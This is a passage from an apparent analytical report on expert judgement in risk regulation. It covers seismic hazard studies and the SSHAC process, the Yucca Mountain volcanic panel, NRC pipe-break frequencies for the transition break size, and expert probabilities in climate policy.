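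NUREG-1150 also covered earthquakes at two of the plants, and calculated the risk twice because there were two rival sets of expert estimates of the earthquake hazard. With figures from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the mean frequency of earthquake-induced core damage at Surry, in Virginia, was about 1.2 in 10,000 a year, which is above the 1 in 10,000 limit. With figures from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, it was about 1 in 40,000 a year, which is below the limit.

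### Livermore against EPRI

Both hazard studies grew out of a reassessment of the large earthquake that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The US Geological Survey had advised the NRC that a similar one might strike elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Because large earthquakes are so rare there, scientists often can't say what causes them, and both studies therefore relied on experts.

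Livermore sent written questionnaires to two panels, one on where and how often earthquakes occur and one on how strongly they shake the ground. The panellists answered anonymously and never met in workshops. EPRI grouped its experts into teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. It gave the teams a shared database and held workshops. EPRI's project staff produced the estimates of ground shaking themselves.

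The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in its review that the two studies ranked the sites in nearly the same order, but Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher, and the means differed even more than the medians. Livermore's first explanation, in 1987, was that the two groups had counted different minimum sizes of earthquake and used different models of shaking, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soils. The Council found this incomplete because it explained the different results but not why competent scientists with similar data had chosen such different inputs.

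Further work at Livermore traced the gap to the way the analysts had elicited those inputs. One fault concerned the standard formula for how often earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more occur in a region:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM.$$

Here $a$ sets the overall rate and $b$ sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. An expert may be unsure of both, but given the record of small earthquakes, choosing one determines the other. Suppose the record shows one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. Then $a$ must be 2.2 if $b$ is 0.8, and 3.0 if $b$ is 1.0. The yearly rate of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more is about 4 in 10,000 with the first pair of values and 1 in 10,000 with the second.

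If an analyst records the two ranges separately and treats them as unrelated, the calculation will also combine $a=3.0$ with $b=0.8$, which gives 25 in 10,000. No expert believes in that combination, since it implies six times as many small earthquakes as the record shows. But if all four combinations count equally, the mean rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes is three times what it should be.

The other fault was that one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave estimates far outside the range of the other four, which shifted the whole panel's result because the answers were combined in an arithmetic mean. A follow-up study in 1993 replaced the separate answers with a composite model. The Council judged that the corrections had reduced the gap from orders of magnitude to small factors, which it considered satisfactory. But according to the NRC's 2012 guidelines, Livermore's means were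 still systematically higher at yearly frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually matters most for plant risk.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI convened the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, under Robert Budnitz, to resolve differences between seismic hazard studies. Its members soon decided to write a better procedure rather than rule on which study was correct, and the NRC published the procedure in 1997. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) explain the decision in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, writing that hazard studies commonly differ because of how people ran them, not because of the science.

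The procedure separates three roles that earlier studies had confused. A proponent argues for a particular model, often their own. An evaluator weighs all the available models. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution that represents the state of knowledge. Experts find it hard to stop being proponents, and the organisers of one early project handed out hats labelled with the roles.

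Budnitz and colleagues thought it might be impossible for experts to agree on one value, or even on one probability distribution. It is far easier for them to agree that a distribution fairly represents the spread of views among informed scientists, including views they think wrong. This is the "census" aim described earlier, and it helps a panel deal with outliers. In a past study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, meaning total destruction, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. A panel that represents its field can ask, with such an expert in the room, how many colleagues would agree, and weight the view accordingly.

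The process tries to make equal weights fair, rather than testing experts on questions with known answers as Cooke's method does. In theory, equal weights suit experts who are equally credible and either fully independent or equally dependent on one another. Seismologists who read the same journals will never be independent, so the organisers try to make them equally dependent, using shared data and long arguments until everyone knows roughly the same things. This removes accidental disagreement, but it also makes a panel's final agreement weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never met.

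The full procedure is expensive, so the committee defined four study levels.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team, the technical integrator | Mostly through the literature |
| 2 | The same | The team also questions proponents and data specialists |
| 3 | A larger team that jointly owns the result | Proponents debate their models at workshops |
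| 4 | A panel of separate evaluators, led by a facilitator who integrates their views | The same, with each evaluator giving an individual assessment |

At every level, teams aim to capture the "center, body, and range" of views: the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and the outer limits. In 1997 these were the views of the informed technical community. The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* refers instead to "technically defensible interpretations", which shifts the aim from counting opinions towards judging arguments. Under the guidelines, teams should leave out models they consider indefensible rather than include them at a token weight for breadth.

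They also concede that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right distribution. A team has to rely instead on having followed the procedure, and on a panel of independent reviewers to confirm this. The reviewers attend throughout and must write a closing letter saying that the team followed the procedure. Good reviewers can catch a neglected data set or a bullying chairman but, like test questions, they can't show whether a probability of 1 in 100,000 is right.

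The National Research Council reviewed the committee's work in the 1990s at the NRC's request. It liked the facilitated workshops best but had fairly deep doubts. The reviewers weren't sure that experts can assess what a whole community thinks across every relevant issue. They found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data warranted. They also thought the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty was of limited help to the final user, because it depends partly on the model an analyst chooses. They suggested that sensible judgement about how to combine the experts' estimates may be at least as valid as a formula. They had also asked the committee to document which lessons came from which past studies, and complained that it hadn't.

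The Council described the product as a way to get "stable results", and there is some evidence of stability. A second panel on volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, gave much the same answer as the first had twelve years before. However, six of its eight members had also sat on the first panel, and agreement between the two does not show that either was right.

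### From a hazard estimate to a limit

A hazard curve gives the yearly probability of each level of shaking. To design a plant, an engineer also needs to know which probability to read off the curve. The NRC has chosen that probability in two ways.

Regulatory Guide 1.165, issued in 1997, set a threshold based on existing plants. NRC staff used Livermore's revised hazard estimates to calculate the median yearly probability that shaking would exceed the design level at each of a set of newer plants. They then chose the midpoint of those values, with half the plants above it and half below. This "reference probability" was 1 in 100,000 a year, and an applicant had to design for the shaking that had the same median probability at the new site.

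The standard was meant to make a new plant about as safe as a typical recent one, so the NRC did not have to argue about how much earthquake risk is acceptable in itself. But by construction, half of the plants in the set fell short of it. The limit was also calculated with the same hazard model as the estimates compared against it. If new research doubled the hazard at every site, a recalculated limit would double too, and new plants would need no extra strength. Keeping the old limit would require new plants to be stronger than the ones used to set it.

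The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), or Regulatory Guide 1.208, provided an alternative to the older guide, which the agency later withdrew. The new approach starts from a target for the plant itself. Shaking should begin to bend its structures significantly and permanently no more than about once in 100,000 years, as a mean estimate. The older guide used the same figure as a median probability of strong shaking.

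The calculation uses two points on the mean hazard curve. Let $S_4$ be the shaking that the site exceeds once in 10,000 years and $S_5$ the shaking it exceeds once in 100,000 years. The design level is

$$S_4\times\max\left(1,\;0.6\left(\frac{S_5}{S_4}\right)^{0.8}\right).$$

If $S_4$ is 0.2 times the acceleration of gravity and $S_5$ is 0.5 times, the multiplier is 1.25 and the plant's design level is 0.25. If $S_5$ is less than about 1.9 times $S_4$, the engineer designs for $S_4$ alone and relies on the margin that building codes already require. The multiplier grows at sites where the rarest earthquakes are much stronger than the merely rare ones. (Where the ratio exceeds 4.2, the guide uses 0.45 times $S_5$ instead.)

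Moving from the median to the mean gave the most pessimistic experts more influence, for the same reason that one outlier had raised Livermore's results. The quality of the elicitation therefore matters more than it did under the old guide. Regulatory Guide 1.208 recommends the SSHAC process for new hazard models.

### The Swiss dispute

PEGASOS, which reported on four Swiss nuclear sites in 2004, was the first Level 4 project outside the United States. The Swiss regulator accepted the study, but its mean hazard estimates were higher than those from studies about fifteen years older, and the plant owners, who would have to act on the new estimates, were unhappy.

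Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, became the main critic. Klügel (2005), in *Expert Judgement Methods*, argued that PEGASOS had not produced results anyone could base a decision on. When he ran hazard curves of this kind through the Gösgen risk model, the distribution for a large early release was so flat that, in his view, one might as well have asked experts for an upper and a lower bound and treated every value between them as equally likely. He compared the decision-maker to Buridan's ass, which starved between two bales of hay because it had no reason to prefer either.

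He blamed the SSHAC process itself. Drawing on Cooke's conditions for rational consensus, he argued that expert judgements must be checked against observations and that observed data should limit extreme judgements. In his view, SSHAC instead produces something closer to a political consensus. He also complained that PEGASOS had used ground conditions that made its results hard to compare with those of other Swiss studies. Elsewhere he summed up the problem as an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties".

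According to the NRC's 2012 guidelines, however, the project's managers re-examined the older studies and found that most of the increase came from those studies' calculation error and mishandling of natural variation in shaking. Two earthquakes of the same size and at the same distance can easily differ by a factor of two in how strongly they shake a site. An analyst who allows too little for this variation will make strong shaking look much rarer than it is. The guidelines also cite a published response by Roger Musson and colleagues, which the NRC considers a refutation of Klügel's conclusion.

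The defenders have the better case on the increase itself, because a higher number doesn't show that the method is bad if the lower one contained a mistake. Klügel's demand for empirical control is harder to dismiss, because no site has a record long enough to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year. Observers can check the part of a hazard curve that covers frequent shaking against records, but regulators care about the rare, strong shaking at the other end. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. Klügel's plant stood to pay for upgrades, while the agency that rejected his conclusion in its guidelines had sponsored SSHAC and built it into its own guidance.

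The NRC now warns in its guidelines that expert judgement is no substitute for data that one can reasonably obtain, which supports part of his complaint. It drew this lesson from PEGASOS, whose organisers had asked a panel to judge the properties of the soil and rock under the plants, which engineers could have measured. The Swiss utilities followed up with a refinement project that collected new site data and kept the SSHAC process.

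### Current practice

Level 3 has become the usual choice for a major study. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC told the operators of every working US plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and they based their reassessments on Level 3 studies. Teams in Canada, South Africa, Spain, Taiwan and Japan have also used that level. The NRC's 2018 guidelines remain the standard text. They require every study to define roles, evaluate all relevant data and models, integrate the results into a distribution, document the work fully and undergo independent peer review. Kevin Coppersmith, who had served on the original committee, helped write the guidelines. The field is small, and the same people often write the rules, run the studies and review them.

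The 2007 version of Regulatory Guide 1.208 is still current, although a 2021 review found that it needed revision, according to an NRC list from August 2025. The agency seems willing to require less analysis where the risk is lower. Undated NRC slides suggest that a Level 1 study of how local soil affects shaking could sometimes be enough for reactors in lower risk tiers.

Part 53, an optional licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026, gives probabilistic analysis a larger role. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that such analysis mostly supplements the older licensing routes, but under Part 53 it determines which equipment counts as safety-critical and shapes emergency planning. Applicants also propose their own risk measures and targets, so the NRC will have to judge the limit as well as the estimate. The package of rule changes proposed in July 2026 also covers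 Part 100, which contains the earthquake requirements. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, the proposed siting criteria are meant to suit a broader range of reactors than the present criteria, which the NRC wrote for large water-cooled plants.

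## What happens when a panel's estimate decides which side of a limit a case falls on?

A panel's uncertainty matters most when its estimate lands close to a limit. That happened at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury its most radioactive nuclear waste. Volcanoes have erupted within 50 km of the site in three episodes over roughly the last two million years. If another episode began nearby, a sheet of magma rising through a crack, called a dike, could cut through the tunnels and reach the waste.

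Federal rules let analysts for the Yucca Mountain repository ignore any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million a year. The Department of Energy (DOE) asked ten volcanologists how often a dike would cut through the repository. *The Yucca Mountain probabilistic volcanic hazard analysis project* describes this as one of the first major expert judgement studies the department authorised for the site.

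### Ten volcanologists and one limit

The experts did not state the frequency directly. As *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1996) explains, each of them built a logic tree, in which every fork is a choice between assumptions: how far back to count eruptions, where to draw the edge of the volcanic zone, how many volcanoes lie buried and uncounted. The expert gave each branch a probability. For every path through the tree, the analysts then divided the region into squares one kilometre wide and calculated

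$$\lambda=\sum_i r_i\,q_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the yearly rate of volcanic events in square $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that an event there sends a dike into the repository. Weighting each path's $\lambda$ by the probability of the path gave a distribution for each expert.

Here are the results as strikes per billion years. On that scale the limit is 10.

| Expert | Mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
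|---|---|---|---|
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 | 74 |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 | 78 |
| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 | 41 |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 | 47 |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 | 45 |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.74 | 35 |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 | 31 |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 | 15 |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 | 18 |
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 | 4.3 |
| All ten, equal weights | 15 | 0.54 | 49 |

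Six of the means are above the limit and four are below it, one of them by 1%. The pooled mean of 15 is above, so DOE had to analyse volcanism. (Later documents give slightly different figures for the same panel. A fact sheet from the Yucca Mountain Project has one chance in 63 million a year, or 16 per billion, and *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* has 17.)

Comparing a different statistic with the limit could have changed the result. Every expert's 5th percentile is below the limit, and every 95th percentile except Duffield's is above it. If each expert's range is treated as lognormal, about 60% of the pooled probability lies below the limit and the pooled median is about 7 per billion. The real pooled distribution is more concentrated around its mean than this approximation, so its median is probably somewhat higher, which would put it very near the limit.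 A regulator who used the median might well have dropped volcanism from the analysis, based on the same ten experts' answers.

The mean was the right choice for this rule, which asks about the chance of a single event in a given period.

The pooling method mattered nearly as much. DOE's analysts gave the experts equal weights and averaged their distributions arithmetically. The geometric mean of the ten individual means is 10.7, just above the limit, and leaving out either Thompson or Hackett would take it below. The arithmetic mean would stay above the limit, at 10.3, even if both were left out.

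The analysts tested how much the result depended on who was on the panel. They recalculated it for every possible subset of the ten experts, then simulated a thousand new panels by drawing ten experts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats. They concluded that repeating the whole study would not give a significantly different answer, mainly because two-thirds of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and only a third from differences between them. That seems fair for the hazard estimate, but it is less reassuring about the verdict, because the pooled mean was only one and a half times the limit. The seven lowest estimates alone average 9.2, which is below the limit. By a rough calculation from the ten means, about 7% of the simulated panels would also have come out below it, and the simulation drew only on experts DOE had already picked.

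The assumed shape of a volcanic event mattered more than any of this. In the main calculation, dikes are sheets that may run for kilometres, so an event centred well outside the repository can still reach it. The analysts also tried treating each event as a point that counts as a strike only if it falls inside the repository or within 250 metres of its boundary. The mean then fell to 5.7, well below the limit. No volcanologist would defend the point version as a description of how magma moves, but an analyst might have used it to save time, and readers could not have detected the simplification from the final number.

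The largest single source of uncertainty within the experts' own estimates is the statistical error in estimating a rate from so few eruptions, which accounts for about 40% of the variance. Disagreement about how eruptions are distributed across the map accounts for another 14%. Duffield's estimate is the lowest because he relied heavily on the most recent past and confined most activity to Crater Flat, a basin next to the mountain.

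Deciding so close a case by a panel's mean was tolerable because exceeding the limit only required DOE to work out what a dike would do to the waste and include the result in its safety case. It did not forbid the repository. An estimate that is wrongly above the limit leads to some unnecessary analysis. Wrongly falling below it is worse, because that removes a whole type of accident from the assessment and nobody looks at it again. A regulator should therefore favor doing the analysis in close cases.

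### New volcanoes and old critics

Three years after the panel reported, an aeromagnetic survey gave DOE a reason to reopen the question. Basalt is magnetic, so such a survey can detect buried volcanoes. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* describes how this one raised the possibility that more of them lay under the sediment near the mountain than anyone had counted. More past eruptions in the same period would mean a higher rate and therefore a higher hazard.

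The 1996 experts had partly allowed for this. Thompson's tree included the possibility of as many hidden events as visible ones, and Walker's allowed for up to four times as many. So a few extra buried volcanoes would not necessarily overturn their estimates, and could just make some branches of the trees more likely than others. After geologists had drilled into several of the magnetic anomalies, DOE convened the second panel, which reached a similar answer in 2008. Most of its members already held a view, so the result is better evidence of how the new data affected such people than of what a fresh set of volcanologists would have concluded.

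Published estimates from outside the panels mostly ranged from 1 in 10 million a year, ten times the limit, to 1 in a billion, a tenth of it. Some researchers went as high as 1 in a million, which is hard to believe. Volcanic events in the whole region have an estimated rate of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year, so for that figure to be right, between a tenth and all of them would have to hit a single small patch of ground.

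The rock provides another check, because the layer that would hold the waste is about 13 million years old and nobody has found a dike in the repository's footprint. The $3/n$ rule therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 2 in 10 million a year for the rate, which agrees with the bound geologists obtained from a fuller statistical analysis. Too few volcanoes have formed nearby in the last million years to support the idea that the rate has risen over time.

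This bound rules out the highest estimates, but it is still twenty times the limit, so it can't show which side of the limit the rate falls on. To show from the rock alone that the rate is below 1 in 100 million a year, geologists would need 300 million years without a dike, and the mountain is less than a twentieth of that age. The choice between 15 per billion, which is above the limit, and 7 per billion, which is below it, had to rest on judgement.

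### From break frequencies to a pipe size

At Yucca Mountain there was one event to place above or below a limit, whereas for reactor pipes the NRC started with a limit of one break in 100,000 reactor-years and wanted to know how wide a break had to be before it became rarer than that. This width is called the transition break size. For larger breaks, a plant's operator could analyse emergency cooling under less strict rules. The limit is fairly cautious, because even if every such break led to core damage, breaks at that rate would account for only a tenth of the NRC's core damage allowance of 1 in 10,000 a year.

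The exercise started from base cases, which were specific pipes under stated conditions. One was a 30-inch pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurised-water reactor. Another was the 10-inch surge line that connects that pipe to the tank controlling the pressure. A few panel members calculated break frequencies for the base cases, some from operating records and others from simulations of growing cracks. Each of the twelve specialists then judged how other pipes and components compared with a base case. If the base-case pipe breaks once in 10 million years, and a specialist thinks the welds in another system are five times as likely to fail, that system contributes five breaks per 10 million years. The analysts added up these contributions to get a total for each specialist and each break size.

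Breaking the question up like this let the specialists work with comparisons they understood. It also made their answers depend on the same base case. If that base case was too low, everyone's total would be lower, and their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it was.

The analysts pooled the totals by taking the geometric mean of each statistic separately, so the group's 95th percentile is the geometric mean of the individual 95th percentiles. This method resembles the percentile averaging that did badly in Colson and Cooke's studies, and it reduces the influence of the most pessimistic specialists. The NRC varied several of its assumptions, including the correction for overconfidence, and found that the group's estimates were most sensitive to the pooling method. Other methods could give significantly higher frequencies, so the NRC did not recommend any one set of figures for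 all uses.

Because the frequency curve is steep, even a large error in the estimated frequency would have moved the pipe size only modestly. In the published figures for pressurised-water reactors, the 95th percentile of the estimated frequency crosses 1 in 100,000 at a break just under 6 inches wide, and it falls tenfold between 3 inches and 7. If it keeps falling at the same proportional rate, pooled estimates four times higher would move the crossing to about 10 inches, and estimates ten times higher would move it to about 14.

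The NRC adjusted the crossing point before using it. It treated 6 to 10 inches as the appropriate range for pressurised-water reactors and 13 to 20 inches for boiling-water reactors, and then looked at which pipes a reactor actually has. In a pressurised-water reactor, the surge line typically has an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches. The next size up is the main loop, at around 30 inches. Its walls are much thicker, and the specialists considered it far less likely to break. The NRC therefore set the transition break size between the two, at the size of the largest pipe attached to the main loop. For boiling-water reactors, it chose the larger of two kinds of pipe that are usually 18 to 24 inches across.

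Other regulators could most usefully copy the practice of drawing the line at a natural gap. By the rough scaling above, the crossing point would pass the surge line only if the pooled frequencies for pressurised-water reactors were four to six times too low. The volcanologists' pooled mean had a margin of a factor of one and a half, and the hazard at Yucca Mountain had no natural gap where anyone could have drawn a line instead.

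The NRC still had to decide how to apply the panel's estimates. When a pipe snaps, water can escape from both ends, and counting both would double the area of the hole. The NRC counted only one end because the panel had estimated the frequency of single openings of a given width. It also considered a smaller break size for the cooler pipes in the loop, where cracks should grow more slowly, but dropped the idea because nobody had asked the panel for frequencies by pipe system.

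### A rule that came back

The estimates took more than three years to go from draft to final report. In a December 2004 letter, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the NRC's technical work, said the draft needed revision before its public release. The NRC released a draft for comment in October 2005 and the final report in 2008.

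The rule that needed the estimates, 10 CFR 50.46a, never took effect. The NRC proposed it in 2005, and its staff sent the commissioners a draft final version in 2010, but the agency then abandoned the work. For more than a decade, no rule used the pipe size that the NRC had carefully argued for.

Interest revived because operators want to use uranium enriched beyond the present standard of 5% and keep it in the reactor for longer. Fuel used this heavily can crumble. In a 2006 test at the Halden reactor in Norway, on a rod well beyond normal use, more than 40% of the fuel turned nearly to powder, and a large amount escaped where the metal cladding had burst. The NRC has since had to consider what such powder would do in a reactor that had just lost its cooling water, which is still not fully understood.

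The transition break size offers a way around this problem. Large breaks are the ones in which analysts expect the cladding to overheat and burst, and the present rules require them to assume that other things go wrong at the same time. Under 50.46a, for breaks above the transition size, they could assume normal conditions, without a loss of outside power or the failure of another piece of safety equipment, and could count on equipment that does not meet the strictest standards. With those assumptions, many plants might be able to show that no cladding would burst. The NRC expects the change to "eliminate or greatly reduce the calculated quantity of fuel dispersal".

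The word "calculated" matters because the rule would let operators set aside a pessimistic combination of failures without making the fuel any stronger or the pipes any less likely to break. The justification is that large breaks are extremely rare, and the evidence for this goes back to the 2008 panel. In 2005 the estimates were meant to relieve operators of a burdensome analysis. They would now also help to permit a new kind of fuel.

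The NRC first took this up in a separate rulemaking on higher-enriched fuel and published a regulatory basis for it in September 2023. It then merged that work into the large licensing package it proposed in July 2026, which is not yet final. The proposed text keeps the transition break size that the staff defined in 2010, but would let operators develop and justify a different one for their plant. Adopting the new section would be voluntary. Operators who adopted it would still have to show that the plant could cope with a complete break of the largest pipe, though under the gentler assumptions, and that any increase in overall risk was small.

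### Checking the panel's figures after twenty years

The NRC re-examined estimates from the early 2000s in several ways before reusing them, and described this work in two white papers in November 2024.

Its engineers began with the base cases, simulating 80 years of operation for four of the original pipes. They used a newer program called xLPR, short for "extremely low probability of rupture", which simulates many pipe lifetimes with randomly varying cracks, stresses and materials. The resulting break frequencies were similar to or lower than those in the 2008 base cases.

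EPRI ran its own simulations with the same program, and Dijamco, Palmer and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the NRC in *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report*. EPRI divided the share of simulated pipes that ruptured within 80 years by 80 and got yearly frequencies of the same order of magnitude as the panel's. When it assumed that operators would notice a leak of one gallon a minute and shut the plant down, no pipes ruptured in the base cases.

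These results have some value because a simulation does not depend on anyone's opinion of how often pipes break. But a count of zero in a finite number of runs only sets an upper bound, just as an accident-free record does. The simulations of the main loop also model only one known form of cracking in one type of weld, because no other form is now active there. The panel had worried partly about forms of decay that nobody had yet seen, which a program can't simulate. EPRI's members would also benefit from the result, although Dijamco and colleagues checked its inputs and questioned its methods.

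The NRC also compared operating records of cracks, thinned walls and leaks from 1970 to 2004 with those since 2005. The later records gave lower frequencies for large breaks in both types of reactor. On its face, this is the strongest evidence of the three, because it comes from real plants and from years the panel could not have known about.

It is only a partial check, however. No large pipe has broken in either period, so what the record contains is precursors, and turning those into a break frequency takes two factors:

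$$\text{break frequency}=\text{precursor frequency}\times P(\text{large break}\mid\text{precursor}).$$

The record supplies the first factor, how often cracks occur, but the second, how often a crack becomes a large break, has to come from modelling. Suppose that cracks have become five times rarer since 2004. The calculated break frequency then also falls fivefold, a sign of better maintenance. But if the modelling makes the second factor twenty times too low, the break frequencies for both periods are also twenty times too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The new record can therefore confirm that the trend is favourable, but not the level of the break frequency, which is what the NRC compares with 1 in 100,000.

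Finally, the NRC consulted its own specialists and two of the original panellists, who confirmed that the 2008 figures are, if anything, too high for today's plants. Neither group identified a general problem that would undermine the pipe size. Two people endorsing a study they took part in adds very little evidence, although they were well placed to say whether anything important had changed. Both groups did raise points that the NRC wrote into the proposal.

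The earlier conclusion that earthquakes did not affect the pipe size was based on hazard curves from Livermore's 1994 revision. Reassessments after Fukushima changed the estimated hazard noticeably at some sites, so the proposal would make each plant repeat the calculation with current figures. Each operator would also have to show that its plant is not unusually prone to breaks.

The panel also assumed that engineers would keep examining welds about as often as they did then, typically once every ten years. Industry groups are now pressing for longer intervals, partly because they consider the risk of a break so low. The NRC says that the effect of longer intervals on the panel's frequency estimates is unknown. Its proposed rule would therefore require operators who adopt it to keep inspecting a sample of welds in the pipes whose failure is considered too unlikely to require strict planning.

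## Where has climate policy used expert probabilities, and where has it set them aside?

Nuclear regulators started with a limit on how often something may go wrong and asked experts whether a site or a pipe met it. The best-known limit in climate policy is a temperature. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5°C, but they did not specify how likely success should be.

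### How governments chose 2°C and 1.5°C

The Conversation's *Why is climate change's 2 degrees Celsius of warming limit so important* traces the 2°C figure to a 1975 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He reasoned that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside anything seen in several hundred thousand years. This argument gives a reason to worry without estimating how likely any particular harm is. Knutti, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, calls the limit a political consensus about what policymakers of the time thought achievable and tolerable.

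Scientists had more influence on the 1.5°C limit. In 2010 governments agreed to review whether their goal was strict enough, and from 2013 to 2015 the review included a "structured expert dialogue" between climate scientists and government delegates. Despite its name, the dialogue was a discussion of the evidence, not structured expert judgement.

Elicited probabilities therefore seem to have played no part in choosing either limit. Both temperatures work like surrogate thresholds, standing in for the "dangerous" interference with the climate that governments promised in 1992 to prevent. The NRC could explain how it derived a pipe size from a frequency of one break in 100,000 reactor-years, but nobody can explain 2°C that way, because governments never stated how much danger they would accept, or at what probability.

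### What the IPCC means by "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, attaches probabilities to many of its findings. It mostly expresses them in words with fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
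| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A "likely range" has at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. If the remaining third is split evenly, the true value has a 17% chance of lying above the range, which is a large risk for anyone building a sea wall.

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a 90% forecast from one poor model.

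Both scales depend on expert judgement, but the IPCC does not elicit it formally. A team of authors reads the literature, argues about it and agrees on a term. Nobody records each author's own probability, tests the authors on questions with known answers or applies a pooling formula. For the fifth assessment, in 2013, the authors rated the range covering the middle 90% of model results for sea level as only "likely", because the models might all be missing something. That was probably wise, but readers cannot reconstruct why the authors chose 66% rather than 75% or 50%.

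Carbon budgets supply a probability that the temperature limits lack. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on emissions. If carbon dioxide may cause further warming of $\Delta T$, and each trillion tonnes causes warming of $k$, then

$$\text{remaining budget}=\frac{\Delta T}{k}\ \text{trillion tonnes}.$$

In its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC put $k$, the warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. To limit further warming from carbon dioxide to 0.2°C, the best estimate of $k$ gives a budget of about 440 billion tonnes, but the upper end of the range gives only 320 billion. The IPCC's budget for 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2020, was 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying within the limit, 400 billion for 67% and 300 billion for 83%. The world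 emits around 40 billion tonnes a year, so requiring an 83% chance instead of 50% cuts the budget by about five years of emissions.

Someone who picks 67% accepts a one-in-three chance of crossing the limit. The 67% mainly reflects uncertainty about $k$ and does not fully cover other uncertainties, which the IPCC listed separately. These include future cuts in gases such as methane, which could shift the budget by 220 billion tonnes or more in either direction. Here the probability converts one surrogate threshold, in degrees, into another, in tonnes.

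### Tipping points and imprecise probabilities

Some of the most feared effects of warming are tipping points, where a small further change in temperature sets off a large change in an ice sheet, a forest or an ocean current. When Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked scientists about them, models could say little about how likely they were. The study covers five events:

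- a near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north
- the melting of Greenland's ice sheet
- the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts each filled in a computer questionnaire alone, and 43 of them gave probabilities. They chose the events they knew about and rated their own expertise. The question was whether each event would be triggered, meaning it would start or become inevitable, under three warming paths to 2200. Once triggered, the loss of an ice sheet could take many more centuries to complete.

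Each expert gave an imprecise probability, which can be understood as a pair of betting prices. If a ticket pays $100 when the event occurs, an expert with a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.7 would buy it for at most $20 and sell it for at least $70. At prices in between, the expert would rather not bet. Someone who knew nothing would give a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. The pipe specialists' ranges differ because their mean would give a single fair price for both buying and selling the ticket.

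To discourage overconfidence, the questionnaire had experts work up to their bounds in steps. They first said whether triggering or not triggering was more likely. They then crossed out any verbal categories that conflicted with their view, and finally gave cautious lower and upper bounds, which they could revise later.

A third of the probability intervals covered at least half the range from 0 to 1. Experts set the lower bound at zero in 71% of cases for low warming, but in only 10% for high warming.

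The researchers pooled estimates only from the people who rated themselves most expert on each event. They had no test scores for setting weights and didn't trust equal weights, so they also calculated the lowest value the pooled lower probability could take if each person's weight ranged from zero to twice an equal share. This amounts to averaging the more sceptical half of the group. They then calculated a lower bound on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events.

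| Warming above the level of 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Policymakers could learn nothing from the upper bounds, which were close to 1 almost everywhere, but the lower bounds are more useful. Even the sceptics, taken together, gave about one chance in six of triggering at least one of these events under medium warming, so a government could not reasonably treat them as remote just because the experts disagreed.

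The panel may have been more worried than the field as a whole, because its members volunteered. Kriegler and colleagues reply that the wide spread of answers doesn't suggest a like-minded group. This only partly answers the concern, because a group can disagree widely and still be too pessimistic on average. It is also hard to observe when most of the events are triggered, so nobody will be able to check the experts' estimates against outcomes soon.

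The study served mainly to show which dangers deserved attention, since there was no limit for it to test. It has since become influential. Lam and Majszak (2022) report that most papers on tipping points rely on expert elicitation and very often cite this study or its companion paper. A policymaker who reads several of these papers may therefore be relying on the same few dozen experts each time.

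### How much will the ice sheets add to the sea?

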